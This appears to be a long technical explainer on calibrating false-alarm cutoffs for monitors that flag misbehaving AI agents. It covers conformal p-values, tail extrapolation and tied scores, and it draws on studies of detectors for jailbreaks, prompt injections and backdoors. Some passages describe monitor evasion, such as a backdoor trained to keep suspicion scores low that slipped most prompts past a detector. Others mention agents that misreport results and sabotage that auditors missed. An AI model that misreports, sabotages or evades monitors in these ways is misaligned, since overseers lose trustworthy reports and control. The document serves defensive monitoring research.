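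*Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2024) presents these methods as a practical compromise between using all the data and keeping computation low. The drawback is that the calibration scores come from many slightly different detectors, while the deployed detector is usually a separate one fitted on all the data. Some variants keep all the detectors and combine their scores for each new example. Hennhöfer and Preisach note that the guarantees differ between methods and are not equivalent to the exact guarantee for a simple split.

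A company with 100,000 trajectories a day should normally just split its data. It might need leave-one-out for a newly launched agent, or for a rare kind of task that has its own cutoff.

### Layerwise convergence fingerprinting

Min and colleagues used leave-one-out to set cutoffs from only 200 clean examples. Their detector, layerwise convergence fingerprinting, targets jailbreaks, prompt injections (instructions planted in text that the model reads) and backdoors (hidden behaviours trained into a model and set off by a trigger, such as a particular phrase). It assumes that hidden states change smoothly from layer to layer on ordinary input and jump when an attack redirects the model.

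The detector uses the hidden states at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything. For each layer $\ell$, it computes the change in hidden state, $\delta_\ell = h_{\ell+1} - h_\ell$, and measures how far that change is from normal with a diagonal Mahalanobis distance, using each coordinate's mean and standard deviation over the clean examples. These distances vary in scale between layers, so the detector standardises each layer's distance using its mean and standard deviation over the clean examples, which gives a vector $z$ with one entry per layer. A second Mahalanobis distance, with a full covariance matrix, combines the entries into the final score.

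The four models in the study have 28 to 48 layers, and 200 examples give only a noisy estimate of how that many layers vary together. Min and colleagues therefore used Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which replaces the sample covariance $C$ with the mixture $(1-\lambda)C + \lambda m I$, where $m$ is the average variance, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a weight estimated from the data.

They refitted the Ledoit–Wolf step 200 times, each time leaving out one example and scoring it, then set the cutoff at the 90th percentile of those scores to target a 10% false-positive rate. When a prompt's score exceeds the cutoff, the system returns a fixed safe reply instead of the model's answer, without human review.

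| Threat | Attacks flagged | False-positive rate (target 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoors, average for each model | 95.8–99.3% | 12.5–15.7% |
| Jailbreaks that tell the model to act as an unrestricted AI | 92–100% | 13–22% |
| Jailbreaks that add an optimised string of gibberish | 65.5–99% | 13–22% |
| Jailbreaks that use softer role-play | 62–100% | 13–22% |
| Injected text instructions | 100% | 13–19% |
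| Injected code in emails | 100% | 14–15% |
| Injected code in programming questions | 43–100% | 13–19% |

The backdoor figures leave out two of the 56 combinations of model, task and attack. In those two, about 77% of triggered prompts escaped detection. Min and colleagues excluded them because the models also showed the backdoor behaviour on clean prompts. Including them would lower the worst model's average from 95.8% to 90.6%.

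The detector combines all the layers because the most informative layer varies by model and attack. A version using only the third-from-last layer did about as well on three of the models, but on Qwen2.5-7B it missed an average of 14.2% of backdoor triggers, compared with 0.9% for the full version. Combining layers also made evasion harder. When an attacker trained a backdoor to keep its suspicion score low, a moderate penalty on the score did not help any of the three triggers tested. A stronger penalty got 76.5% of prompts with one trigger past the full detector, but only 16.5% and 4.0% with the other two.

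A detector that reads only the end of the prompt misses what the model does next. Its predictions of wrong answers to trick questions were close to chance, with an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.58. An agent that starts normally and later misreports its results would probably also go undetected, unless the detector ran again at each step.

The false-positive rates in the table are also far too high for human review. At 15%, the example company would face 15,000 false flags a day. Min and colleagues did not test a cutoff near 0.1%, and 200 examples are too few to set one. A much stricter cutoff would still catch some attacks. In one email example, an injected text instruction scored between 19 and 38 on three models whose cutoffs were between 4.7 and 5.8. But a programming question containing malicious code scored 3.65 on Llama-3, below both the cutoff of 5.57 and the 4.24 that the same question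 scored without it.

### Why the false alarms exceeded the target

Min and colleagues attribute the excess false alarms to finite-sample variance at 200 examples. This is plausible for a single test. With an ideal split and 200 calibration examples, the false-positive rate has a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points around the 10% target. Measuring that rate on about 200 clean prompts adds a similar error, which brings the total standard deviation to about 3 points, so a measured rate of 14% would not be unusual.

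Random variation should produce rates below the 10% target about as often as above it, but 53 of the 56 backdoor tests had rates above 10%, one was exactly 10% and two were below. Rates were also above 10% for jailbreaks on all four models and for prompt injection in all eight combinations of model and setting.

These tests aren't independent, since results for the same model and task evidently vary together. With the single-layer detector on Llama-3, the false-positive rate averaged 16.6% across the seven backdoors that made the model insult users and 7.6% across the seven that made it refuse requests. Averaging the full detector's 56 results by model and task gives eight numbers, all above 10%. If the eight groups were independent and each equally likely to fall above or below 10%, all eight would fall above it about once in 256 tries. The groups probably share some prompts, so the real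 probability is higher, but variance alone still looks like a poor explanation.

A small part of the excess may come from the usual percentile formula, which gives an average false-positive rate of about 10.4% with 200 examples and 11% with the 80 used in each prompt-injection test.

The leave-one-out procedure may explain more of the excess. Min and colleagues describe refitting only the Ledoit–Wolf step when they leave out an example. If their code does just that, the means and standard deviations in the earlier steps still come from all 200 examples, including the one being scored. This would be the preprocessing leak that Moscovich and Rosset warn about, and it would make the calibration scores too low. This explanation is an inference from the written description of the method, which doesn't attribute the excess to a leak.

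The effect could be large enough to matter. Llama-3-8B has 4,096 activations per layer. If these were independent and normally distributed, a new example's distance at each layer would be about 1% longer on average than that of an example used to compute the means and standard deviations. The distances would have a standard deviation of only about 1.1% of their mean, so the shift would be nearly one standard deviation. Real activations are strongly correlated, which spreads out the distances and makes a 1% shift matter less.

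The prompt-injection tests offer some support for this explanation. Cross-validation drew their calibration and test examples from the same pool of 100, so a mismatch between the two kinds of data can't explain their average false-positive rate of 15.1%. But the leak should be worse with the 80 examples used in these tests than with the 200 used for backdoors, and the backdoor average was nearly as high, at 14.5%. This comparison is weak because the two sets of tests used different prompts. Recomputing every mean and standard deviation without the left-out example would test the explanation directly, by showing whether the excess shrinks.

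Checking the final cutoff on fresh normal data would catch this kind of mistake, whatever the cause. If the team adjusts the cutoff to fit that data, it needs another fresh set to test the adjusted cutoff.

### What counts as normal data

Min and colleagues found that a general set of instruction prompts did not work as calibration data for an email assistant or for programming questions, so they had to use clean examples from each setting. The calibration set should therefore match the deployment's own mix of tasks, tools, languages and system prompts (the operator's standing instructions to the model). It should also include routine failures, such as crashed tools and abandoned tasks, because a detector may well score those as unusual.

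The held-out normal data needs to match in task length too, although longer tasks don't always score higher. In the prompt-injection tests, longer injections raised the suspicion score less than shorter ones did.

Unusual but harmless examples change the score itself when they are in the fitting set, because the detector learns that such work is normal, but they only move the cutoff when they are in the calibration set. If 20 of 10,000 calibration tasks were in Swahili and all scored very high, they would take all of the top seven places, and the cutoff would rise too high to catch misbehaviour in every other language. It is better to put some of these tasks in the fitting set as well, or to give Swahili its own cutoff.

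Chen and colleagues explored a version of this idea. Their detectors sort safe inputs into clusters and measure how far a new input lies from the nearest cluster. By default, they apply the same cutoff to every cluster, but unsafe inputs were concentrated in a few of them. Rescaling the scores separately for each cluster improved detection but required a small labelled set that included unsafe examples.

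Near-duplicates cause two problems. If copies of the same scheduled job land in both the fitting set and the calibration set, the calibration scores are too low, much as they would be without a split, so the team should put all copies of a job in the same set. Copies within the calibration set also make it look larger than it is, since 500 runs of one job provide little more information than one. Deleting all but one is right only if reviewers will also receive those runs as one item. Otherwise the job will be rarer in the calibration set than in live traffic, and if it tends to score high, the false-positive rate will exceed the target.

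The normal data may also contain misbehaviour that nobody has noticed. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a calibration set of 10,000 tasks contains about one such case, which moves the cutoff by at most one place in the ranking of scores. At 1 in 1,000, it contains about ten. If those ten have the highest scores, a cutoff at the seventh-highest score falls on a misbehaving task, and the detector will miss a large share of similar cases.

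Reading the 50 highest-scoring calibration tasks takes about 12 hours at 15 minutes each, and these are the tasks that could raise the cutoff. The team should remove only the tasks that reviewers confirm as misbehaviour. If it also removes tasks that are merely odd, the cutoff will be too low for live traffic, which will continue to include odd tasks. Reviewers can still misjudge tasks, given that Shenoy and colleagues' auditors did little better than chance at recognising sabotage.

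Misbehaviour in the fitting set is harder to handle, since the detector may learn to treat it as normal and give it a low score. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) fits its detector on roughly 10,000 ordinary user prompts without checking each one, arguing that a general collection of prompts will contain almost no rare backdoor triggers. This argument is reasonable when the trigger is a secret phrase, but less so for a habit such as overstating test results, which an agent might show in 1% of its tasks.

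### Cutoffs beyond the range of the data

A cutoff taken from ranked scores can't go beyond the highest calibration score. A team with 200 normal tasks and a false-alarm limit of 0.076% has to collect more data or assume a shape for the upper tail of the score distribution.

The standard assumption for the Mahalanobis distance is that its square follows a chi-square distribution. This holds, with $d$ degrees of freedom, if hidden states follow a multivariate normal distribution with $d$ features and the team knows the true $\mu$ and $\Sigma$. The team can then look up the cutoff in a table. With 32 features and a target of 0.1%, the cutoff for the squared distance is 62.5.

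In practice, the team has to estimate $\mu$ and $\Sigma$. *Assessing and Visualizing Matrix Variate Normality* (2019) gives the exact result for the examples used in the estimate, whose squared distances follow a rescaled Beta distribution with an upper limit of $(n-1)^2/n$. *Model-Based Clustering with Sequential Outlier Identification using the Distribution of Mahalanobis Distances* (2025) uses the Beta distribution to find outliers within the fitted data. Neither the chi-square nor the Beta distribution is exactly right for new examples, which tend to lie further out. *New insights into the statistical properties of M-estimators* (2017) derives a beta-prime distribution for complex-valued signals, which approaches the chi-square as the sample grows. For ordinary real-valued data, the squared distance of a new example follows a rescaled F distribution:

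$$D^2 \sim \frac{d\,(n^2-1)}{n\,(n-d)}\,F_{d,\,n-d}$$

The correction is large in small samples. With 32 features and 200 fitting examples, a chi-square cutoff set to flag 0.1% of normal examples flags about 2.4% of new ones, even if the data are exactly Gaussian. With 10,000 fitting examples, it flags about 0.11%.

More data won't fix the chi-square cutoff if the data aren't Gaussian. *Calibration of robust covariance estimation under heavy tails* (2026) replaces it with a cutoff based on the multivariate Student-t distribution, in which extreme values are more common, and multiplies that by a small-sample correction obtained by simulation. If the data follow a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom, a chi-square cutoff meant to flag 0.1% of normal examples flags nearly 10% of them.

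Min and colleagues' detector shows how unreliable the chi-square assumption can be for language models. For a 10% target, the chi-square distribution implies a cutoff of 6.5 on Llama-3, which has 32 layers, and 7.4 on Gemma-2, which has 42. In the worked examples, the cutoffs from clean data were 5.15 on Llama-3 and 5.75 on Gemma-2 for emails, and 5.57 and 7.82 for programming questions. The chi-square cutoff was too low for programming questions on Gemma-2 and too high in the other three cases, probably in part because shrinkage changes the scale of the scores.

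Setting the cutoff at a number of standard deviations has similar problems. Haselhorst and colleagues standardise each score by the mean and standard deviation of a held-out harmless group. A cutoff of three standard deviations flags 0.13% of normal examples if the scores are normally distributed, but the rate could be as high as 10% if nothing is assumed about the distribution. For some attacks, the choice of cutoff hardly matters. In one model, prompts that triggered a backdoor by gushing about Harry Potter scored 204 standard deviations above normal. The choice matters much more for a backdoor that slanted political answers for users who claimed to work for the federal government. Its triggers scored 7.0 standard deviations above normal, and similar prompts that did not trigger it scored 3.7.

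Extreme value theory makes a weaker assumption, because it models only the upper tail. For a wide range of distributions, the amounts by which scores exceed a high level $u$ approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. If $n_u$ of the $n$ calibration scores lie above $u$, the cutoff for a rate $\alpha$ is

$$t = u + \frac{\beta}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{\alpha n}{n_u}\right)^{-\xi} - 1\right]$$

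The scale $\beta$ and the shape $\xi$ come from fitting the scores above $u$. A positive $\xi$ means a heavy tail, and a negative one means the scores have an upper limit. At $\xi = 0$ the tail is exponential, and the formula becomes $t = u + \beta\ln(n_u/(\alpha n))$. Siffer, Fouque and colleagues popularised this method for anomaly detection in *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory* (2017).

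Suppose the company has 1,000 normal tasks and fits the top 50 scores, with $u = 5$ and $\beta = 1$. For a false-flag rate of 0.076%, the cutoff is 9.2 if $\xi$ is 0, 11.6 if it is 0.2 and 7.8 if it is −0.2. With only 50 scores, the standard error of $\xi$ is about 0.14, so the data could easily be consistent with all three values. If the company uses a cutoff of 9.2 and the true $\xi$ is 0.2, it will get about 240 false flags a day instead of 76. If the true $\xi$ is −0.2, it will get fewer than one a day, and the cutoff will be much stricter than it needs to be.

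Smoothing the calibration scores into a continuous curve also produces cutoffs beyond the range of the observed scores. Hennhöfer and colleagues include this option in their software but warn that it has no finite-sample guarantees.

All these methods assume that the unseen part of the tail follows the same pattern as the part the team has seen. A new customer who writes in an unfamiliar language creates a separate cluster of high scores, which no curve fitted to earlier scores can predict.

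Extrapolation is easiest to defend over a short distance, for example when a team with 1,000 normal tasks wants a rate of 0.05%. The cutoff should also stay roughly the same when the team changes $u$. Even then, an extrapolated cutoff is best treated as provisional, for the first days of a new agent or for a rare kind of task. An agent that completes 100,000 tasks a day soon produces enough scores to replace it with a cutoff taken directly from the ranked scores, if the team can keep misbehaviour out of the new sample.

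## What conformal methods guarantee about false alarms

With $n$ calibration tasks and a cutoff at the $k$-th highest score, a new normal task is flagged with average probability $k/(n+1)$. This conformal guarantee holds for any shape of score distribution, and its main condition is that the calibration tasks and the new task are exchangeable. The average is taken over possible calibration sets, so a team that sets one cutoff and keeps it for weeks may see a false-alarm rate above or below $k/(n+1)$.

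### Exchangeability and the conformal p-value

Let $S_1, \dots, S_n$ be the calibration scores and $S_{n+1}$ the score of a new normal task. These scores are exchangeable if every reordering of them has the same joint distribution. Informally, someone shown all $n+1$ scores in random order could pick out the new one no better than by chance.

Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Random draws without replacement from a single pool of tasks are also exchangeable, even though they aren't independent. Scores that drift upwards from month to month are not exchangeable, because the newest score is the most likely to be the highest.

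The conformal p-value is the new score's rank among the calibration scores, expressed as a fraction:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i \le n : S_i \ge S_{n+1}\}}{n+1}$$

If six of 9,999 calibration tasks score at least as high as a new task, the new task's p-value is 7/10,000, or 0.07%. This is not the probability that the task is normal, which also depends on the base rate of misbehaviour and on how misbehaving tasks score.

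The rule is to flag a task when $p \le \alpha$. This happens exactly when the task's score exceeds the $k$-th highest calibration score, where $k$ is $\alpha(n+1)$ rounded down. A team that uses this cutoff is therefore using conformal p-values, whether or not it computes them.

### Why the average rate stays below the limit

Sort all $n+1$ scores from highest to lowest, and suppose for now that no two are equal. Let $R$ be the new score's place in the list. Exchangeability makes each of the $n+1$ places equally likely. Exactly $R-1$ calibration scores are higher than the new one, so $p = R/(n+1)$ and

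$$\Pr(p \le \alpha \mid \text{normal}) = \Pr\big(R \le \alpha(n+1)\big) = \frac{\lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

The rounding makes the rule stricter than necessary by less than $1/(n+1)$.

The bound still holds when scores are tied, because the p-value counts every calibration score equal to the new one, which ranks the new score last among those tied with it. If each of the $n+1$ scores were treated as the new one in turn, at most $k$ of them would therefore receive a p-value of $k/(n+1)$ or less.

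The 1 in the numerator counts the new score itself. Without it, a task that scored above all 99 calibration tasks would have a p-value of zero, even though one normal task in 100 scores that high by chance.

The same proof works for the highest score in a whole task. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) applies it to probes on the internal states of models that control robots, using the highest score from each successful episode for calibration.

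The proof assumes that the team froze the detector before scoring the calibration set, but not that the detector is accurate. Hennhöfer and colleagues note that the guarantee comes from the calibration procedure rather than the detector. A detector that produced random numbers would also satisfy the bound, but it would flag only 0.1% of misbehaving tasks, the same rate as for normal ones.

### The rate for one calibration set

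The bound is a marginal guarantee, meaning it holds on average over possible calibration sets as well as new tasks. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that this may not satisfy a company that has paid for one dataset and must keep using it. The method is guaranteed to work on average across many companies with different datasets, but each company compares every new task with the same calibration scores. A company that drew an unlucky set will therefore get too many false flags for as long as it uses that set.

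For continuous scores, we can work out how much the true rate varies. Replace each calibration score with the share of all normal tasks that score higher. These shares are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The true false-positive rate at the $r$-th highest calibration score is then the $r$-th smallest of $n$ uniform numbers, which follows a Beta distribution:

$$\mathrm{FPR} \sim \mathrm{Beta}(r,\; n-r+1)$$

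Across calibration sets, the true false-alarm rate has a mean of $r/(n+1)$, consistent with the rank argument, and a standard deviation of roughly $1/\sqrt{r}$ of the mean. The spread therefore depends on $r$, the number of calibration scores that reach the cutoff, and not just on the total number of scores. With 100 calibration examples and a 10% target, about 5.5% of calibration sets produce a true rate above 15%. With 1,600 examples and a 1% target, about 3% of calibration sets still produce a true rate above 1.5%.

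The example company sets its cutoff at the seventh-highest of 10,000 calibration scores, which keeps the false-alarm rate, averaged over possible calibration sets, below its 0.076% limit. But with 36% of those sets the true rate would exceed the limit, and with 13% the company would get more than 100 false flags a day, more than its reviewers can handle.

### Cutoffs with a stated confidence

A stronger, calibration-conditional guarantee allows the true false-alarm rate to exceed $\alpha$ for at most a small share $\delta$ of possible calibration sets. With $\delta$ = 5%, the team can be 95% confident that its cutoff keeps the false-alarm rate at or below $\alpha$.

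To find such a cutoff, imagine the ideal one, which exactly a share $\alpha$ of normal tasks exceed. The $r$-th highest calibration score lies below the ideal cutoff only if fewer than $r$ calibration scores lie above it. The number that do is binomial when the tasks are independent, so the team takes the largest $r$ for which

$$\sum_{j=0}^{r-1} \binom{n}{j}\alpha^j(1-\alpha)^{n-j} \le \delta$$

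The strictest cutoff that the data can supply is the highest calibration score, $r = 1$. The sum then has one term, $(1-\alpha)^n$, the probability that no calibration score lies above the ideal cutoff. Setting $(1-\alpha)^n \le \delta$ and taking logarithms gives the smallest usable calibration set:

$$n \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

For the average guarantee, $\alpha(n+1)$ only has to reach 1.

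| Permitted false-positive rate | Normal tasks for the average guarantee | For 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.076% | 1,315 | 3,941 | 6,058 |

With 999 tasks and a 0.1% limit, the average guarantee holds, but the chance that the true rate exceeds the limit is 37%.

This calculation comes from Neyman–Pearson classification, which aims to minimise one kind of error while keeping the other below a fixed limit. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, turned it into a general procedure for any classifier that produces a score. They also simulated the usual practice of choosing the lowest cutoff that keeps the sample error rate at or below 5%. In 1,000 simulated datasets, only about half of these cutoffs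 had a true error rate below 5%, and five-fold cross-validation did no better. Their procedure kept the true rate below the limit with the guaranteed 95% probability.

The extra confidence requires a stricter cutoff. With 10,000 calibration tasks, the example company would have to use the third-highest score instead of the seventh-highest. It would then average 30 false flags a day instead of 70, but miss more misbehaviour. With 100,000 tasks, it could use the 62nd-highest score instead of the 76th, so the guarantee would tighten the cutoff much less.

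The average guarantee may well be enough for an ordinary review queue. Nearly all flags are false, so a team that receives 150 a day instead of 76 will notice within a few days. The confidence guarantee is more useful when each alarm halts an agent, or when traffic is so light that an excessive rate would take months to notice.

Gao stresses that the confidence guarantee also requires the calibration tasks to be independent draws from the same distribution as live normal tasks, which is a stronger condition than exchangeability. Suppose a pool of 3,000 tasks consists of ten near-identical runs of each of 300 jobs. A task picked at random from the pool is exchangeable with the rest, but for future jobs the pool is worth only 300 independent examples. If the threshold is set at the pool's highest score, the chance that the false-positive rate exceeds 0.1% is about 74%, not the 5% that the formula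 gives for 3,000 independent tasks.

A team must also fix $\alpha$ before it looks at the scores. To compare several cutoffs before choosing one, it needs a bound that holds for all of them at once. Bates and colleagues obtain such a bound by enlarging the p-values. With 1,000 calibration examples and 90% confidence, their adjustment based on the Simes inequality raises the smallest possible p-value from about 0.1% to 0.46%, and a p-value of 2.5% to about 3.8%.

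### When no cutoff qualifies

A team with 500 normal tasks can't certify a false-alarm rate of 0.076% by either method. The smallest p-value it can obtain is 1/501, or about 0.2%, so even the most extreme score wouldn't trigger a flag. The correct output is then abstention, a report that the data don't support any cutoff.

Software usually represents abstention as an infinite cutoff, so the detector never raises an alarm. Its measured false-positive rate is then zero, which can be mistaken for success. Gao treats such zeros as an automatic result of the cutoff and reports one benchmark, with only 23 independent normal units, as an abstention.

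Setting the threshold at the highest score among the 500 tasks limits the false alarm rate to at most 0.6%, with 95% confidence. That limit allows about 600 false flags a day at the example company, but only about six at a company that runs 1,000 tasks a day.

### Conformal risk control

So far, every false flag has counted the same. Conformal risk control extends the average guarantee to losses of different sizes. Let $L_i(t)$ be the loss on calibration task $i$ at cutoff $t$. The loss must never increase as the cutoff rises, and it must always lie between 0 and a known maximum $B$. To keep the expected loss at or below $\rho$, the team takes the lowest cutoff that satisfies

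$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(t) + B}{n+1} \le \rho$$

If the team also knew the new task's losses, it could choose the cutoff at which all $n+1$ losses averaged $\rho$, and by symmetry the new task's expected loss would be at most $\rho$. It doesn't know them, so the formula uses the worst-case loss, $B$, which can only make the cutoff stricter. When the loss is 1 for a false flag and 0 otherwise, the cutoff is again the $k$-th highest calibration score.

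Unequal losses are useful when the budget is in minutes, because some audits take longer than others. Suppose the company has nine hours a day to audit false flags, or 0.0054 minutes for each of its 100,000 tasks, and stops any such audit after 60 minutes. With 100,000 calibration tasks, the limit is 540 minutes. The formula adds 60 minutes for the new task, so the company can lower the cutoff until auditing all the flagged calibration tasks would take 480 minutes. With 10,000 calibration tasks, the limit is 54 minutes, which is less than the 60 added for the new task, so no cutoff meets it. The company would also need to know how long audits of the high-scoring calibration tasks take.

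*ConfGuard* (2026) applies the method to whole trajectories of agents that plan machine maintenance. If the trajectories are exchangeable and all other settings are fixed in advance, the losses are exchangeable too. A weak prediction model then reduces detection, but the expected rate of false abstentions stays within the limit.

### Tests on whole responses

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested cutoffs of this kind on text as a model writes it. A separate verifier model gives each step a safety score, and the monitor raises an alarm at the first step that scores below a fixed cutoff. Any alarm during a safe response counts as a false alarm, so the cutoff is calibrated on whole responses. They tested one cutoff from conformal risk control and a stricter one from an upper confidence bound on the false-alarm rate.

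In the first test, the monitor had to catch wrong solutions to mathematics problems from Claude Haiku 4.5, which got 90% right, and Mistral-7B, which got 26% right. Both cutoffs kept false alarms within their own guarantees. The cutoff from conformal risk control caught more wrong solutions, as expected from its looser setting. Both cutoffs raised the alarm about halfway through a solution, much earlier than e-valuator, a more elaborate monitor that trains a separate estimator for each step. One version of e-valuator also exceeded its false-alarm targets of 5% and 10% on Mistral.

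False alarms also stayed under control in two tests on harmful text, but detection varied widely. The monitor caught nearly all the harmful responses in one dataset when it used a verifier fine-tuned for the task. With Llama Guard, a general-purpose safety classifier, its detection rate never reached 80% on conversations in which people had tried to provoke harmful answers.

Schirmer and colleagues also replaced the mathematics verifier with the probability that Mistral had already assigned to its least likely token in each step. With a false-alarm limit of about 30%, detection fell from over 90% to around 50%. This doesn't show how well a trained probe would do, because a probe uses hidden states rather than token probabilities. The limits in that comparison ranged from 5% to 50%, and even 5% would mean 5,000 false flags a day at the example company. The experiments are good evidence that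 the calibration works as the theory predicts, but they can't show how much a monitor would catch with a 0.1% limit.

### Tests on email classifiers

Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, went down to stricter limits, though with classifiers that read text rather than activations. They calibrated three scorers on 2,000 legitimate emails and tested them on 3,911 other legitimate emails and 4,080 phishing or spam messages. One scorer was BERT, a small language model, which they had fine-tuned for the task. The other two were Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, which they simply asked for a probability. For comparison, they also set an ordinary cutoff from a separate validation set. With a limit of 1%:

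| Scorer | Distinct scores | Ordinary cutoff: false-positive rate | Ordinary cutoff: detection | Conformal cutoff: false-positive rate | Conformal cutoff: detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

The conformal cutoffs all kept false alarms within the limit, while the ordinary cutoff for Claude produced four times the allowed rate. The conformal correction can't explain much of that difference, because with this many examples it moves the cutoff by at most about one place in the ranking. Sampling error among the 1,705 legitimate validation emails is also far too small to explain it. The likelier cause is how each method treated tied scores. With only 11 possible scores, many emails may share the score at the 99th percentile, and a rule that flags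 scores equal to the cutoff flags all of them. This is an inference, but it fits the result for BERT, whose ordinary cutoff worked well on the same emails. A team could probably get most of the conformal method's benefit by handling ties properly.

Coarse scores also leave part of the permitted false-alarm rate unused. Claude's conformal cutoff was the same at a 5% limit as at 1%, because no usable score lay in between. At a limit of 0.1%, close to the one for the example company, BERT detected 96.8% of the bad emails, GPT-4o 56.4% and Claude 4.0%. Two standard corrections, temperature scaling and isotonic regression, did not help Claude or GPT-4o at the 1% limit, because adjusting a handful of values doesn't create new ones between them.

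Finer scores improved detection. When Bista and colleagues ran GPT-4o with some randomness and averaged three runs, the number of distinct scores rose from 33 to 105 and detection rose from 28.5% to 73.2%, with a false-positive rate of about 0.5% in both cases. An activation probe already produces nearly continuous scores, so in this respect it should behave more like BERT.

The detection rates probably overstate how well the scorers detect fraud. About 71% of the bad emails were spam rather than phishing, and a simple classifier could tell which collection an email came from with 97.7% accuracy, so a scorer may have learned differences between the collections instead of signs of fraud.

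Bista and colleagues also varied the number of calibration emails for BERT. The false-positive rate averaged 0.6% at every size, but its standard deviation fell from 0.6 percentage points with 100 emails to 0.3 with 500 and 0.2 with 1,000. They report a standard deviation of 0.0 for the full 2,000, but only because there was one such set to draw. The Beta formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.2 points for 2,000 independent emails and a 1% limit.

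### Tied scores and the floor they create

All the guarantees here assume that the detector flags only scores strictly above the cutoff, $S > t$. Flagging scores equal to the cutoff as well makes a difference only when there are ties. Under the strict rule, ties make the true false-alarm rate lower than the bound. If the detector also flags scores equal to the cutoff, the rate can exceed the bound by the size of the tied block.

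Ties are worst at the highest possible score, because a cutoff must flag all the tasks with that score or none of them. If a share $f$ of normal tasks has that score, no false-positive rate between 0 and $f$ is achievable, even with more calibration data.

Two monitors in Pramod and colleagues' benchmark had an extreme version of this problem. Both prompted a language model to score the harmfulness of a conversation's content from 1 to 10. In the tests with planted instructions, no cutoff could bring their false-positive rates below 63% and 86%, respectively, against a limit of 10%. The harmless conversations in these tests also contained planted instructions, which the agent had refused to follow, so a monitor that judged the content could hardly distinguish them from attacks. When prompted to judge the agent's actions instead, the same model caught 99.7% of the attacks within the 10% limit.

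Taking the highest score over a task makes saturation more common. If one normal step in 10,000 reaches the maximum, about 0.2% of 20-step tasks reach it, which is more than twice the company's limit.

If the ties don't come from rounding, the team can break them at random. With GPT-4o and a 1% limit, random tie-breaking raised detection from 56.4% to 80.0%, with an average false-positive rate of 1.1%. Because 17.2% of the decisions then depended on a random number, Bista and colleagues prefer repeatable decisions. That seems right for blocking an email or halting an agent. Repeatability matters less when choosing which finished trajectories to read, since the alternative may be to read none of the tied ones.

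### What the guarantees leave out

Both guarantees concern only normal tasks. A team can instead guarantee detection by calibrating on unsafe examples and accepting whatever false-alarm rate results, as Schirmer and colleagues did in a further experiment. With only 14 independent examples of misbehaviour and a cutoff just below their lowest score, a team can be 95% confident of catching at least 80% of similar cases. The difficulty is that future misbehaviour would have to come from the same distribution as the 14 examples. The false-alarm rate could also be far higher than reviewers can handle.

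**Precision.** At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the company's reviewers receive about 100 false flags a day, and between zero and ten real ones. Precision could therefore be anything from 0% to 9%. (Benjamini–Hochberg selection, a different procedure, limits the expected share of false flags among all flags.)

A limit on the overall false-alarm rate does not ensure equal rates across task types. The overall rate can be 0.1% when the rate is about 5% on a rare kind of task that makes up 1% of traffic and 0.05% on the rest. Setting a separate cutoff for each of 20 task types would need 2,995 normal tasks per type at 95% confidence for each cutoff. To be 95% confident that all 20 rates are within the limit, the simplest correction is to divide $\delta$, the allowed chance of exceeding the limit, by 20. This raises the requirement to 5,989 tasks per type, or about 120,000 in total. Repeated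 recalibration also increases the chance of exceeding the limit at least once. If a team draws a fresh calibration set every month, and each has a 5% chance of giving too high a rate, the chance of at least one such month in a year could be as high as 46%.

A conformal guarantee covers only the decision that was calibrated, so a system can use conformal methods without having a guarantee on its alarms. *From Actions to Understanding* (Kaur, Padhi and colleagues, 2026) used conformal p-values to label each step of an agent's work as successful or failing, then trained linear probes on the agent's hidden states to predict the labels. The guarantee bounds errors in the labels, but not the further errors the probes can make.

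The guarantees stop applying under drift, when live normal tasks no longer resemble the calibration set. When Bista and colleagues calibrated BERT on legitimate emails from one collection and tested it on another, the false-positive rate was 2.1% instead of the permitted 1%. With the collections swapped, GPT-4o's rate was 1.7%. Claude stayed within the limit in both directions.

If the total variation distance between the two distributions, the largest difference in probability that they assign to any event, is $\varepsilon$, the average false-positive rate is at most $\alpha + \varepsilon$. A small $\varepsilon$ matters little when the limit is 5%, but much more when the limit is strict. For example, if a new customer's work makes up 0.5% of normal traffic and all of it scores high, a false-positive rate limited to 0.1% can rise to 0.6%. Weighted and adaptive conformal methods can correct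 for some kinds of drift, but they require their own assumptions. Bista and colleagues recommend scoring a fresh set of legitimate examples and recalibrating after any change to the model or its prompt, before the system goes back into use.

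## Fixed cutoffs, daily rankings and two-stage screening

A cutoff fixed in advance is one way to choose the 100 trajectories that the example company's reviewers can audit each day. The company could instead wait until evening and audit the day's 100 highest scores. It could also limit the share of its flags that are false, or have a second automated check clear most flags before a person sees them.

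### A fixed cutoff or the day's top 100

With a fixed cutoff, the detector can raise an alarm while an agent is still working, which leaves time to stop it before it sends an email or makes a payment. However, the reviewers' workload varies from day to day. At the cutoff that produces 84 flags on an average day, reviewers could typically handle about 16 more, but they still get more than 100 flags on about 4% of days.

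Auditing the day's top 100 fills every place. It also needs no calibration set, because it uses only the order of the day's scores. If a model update raised every score by the same amount, a fixed cutoff could flood the reviewers, while the top 100 would stay the same. (The steady count would also hide the update from anyone who watched only the workload.)

But a daily ranking can't identify the top 100 tasks until the day is over. If tasks finish evenly around the clock and the ranking runs at midnight, the average flag is 12 hours old by then. The team could instead review the top four every hour, which would cut the average wait to half an hour, but if eight misbehaving tasks finished in the same hour, at least four of them would go unread.

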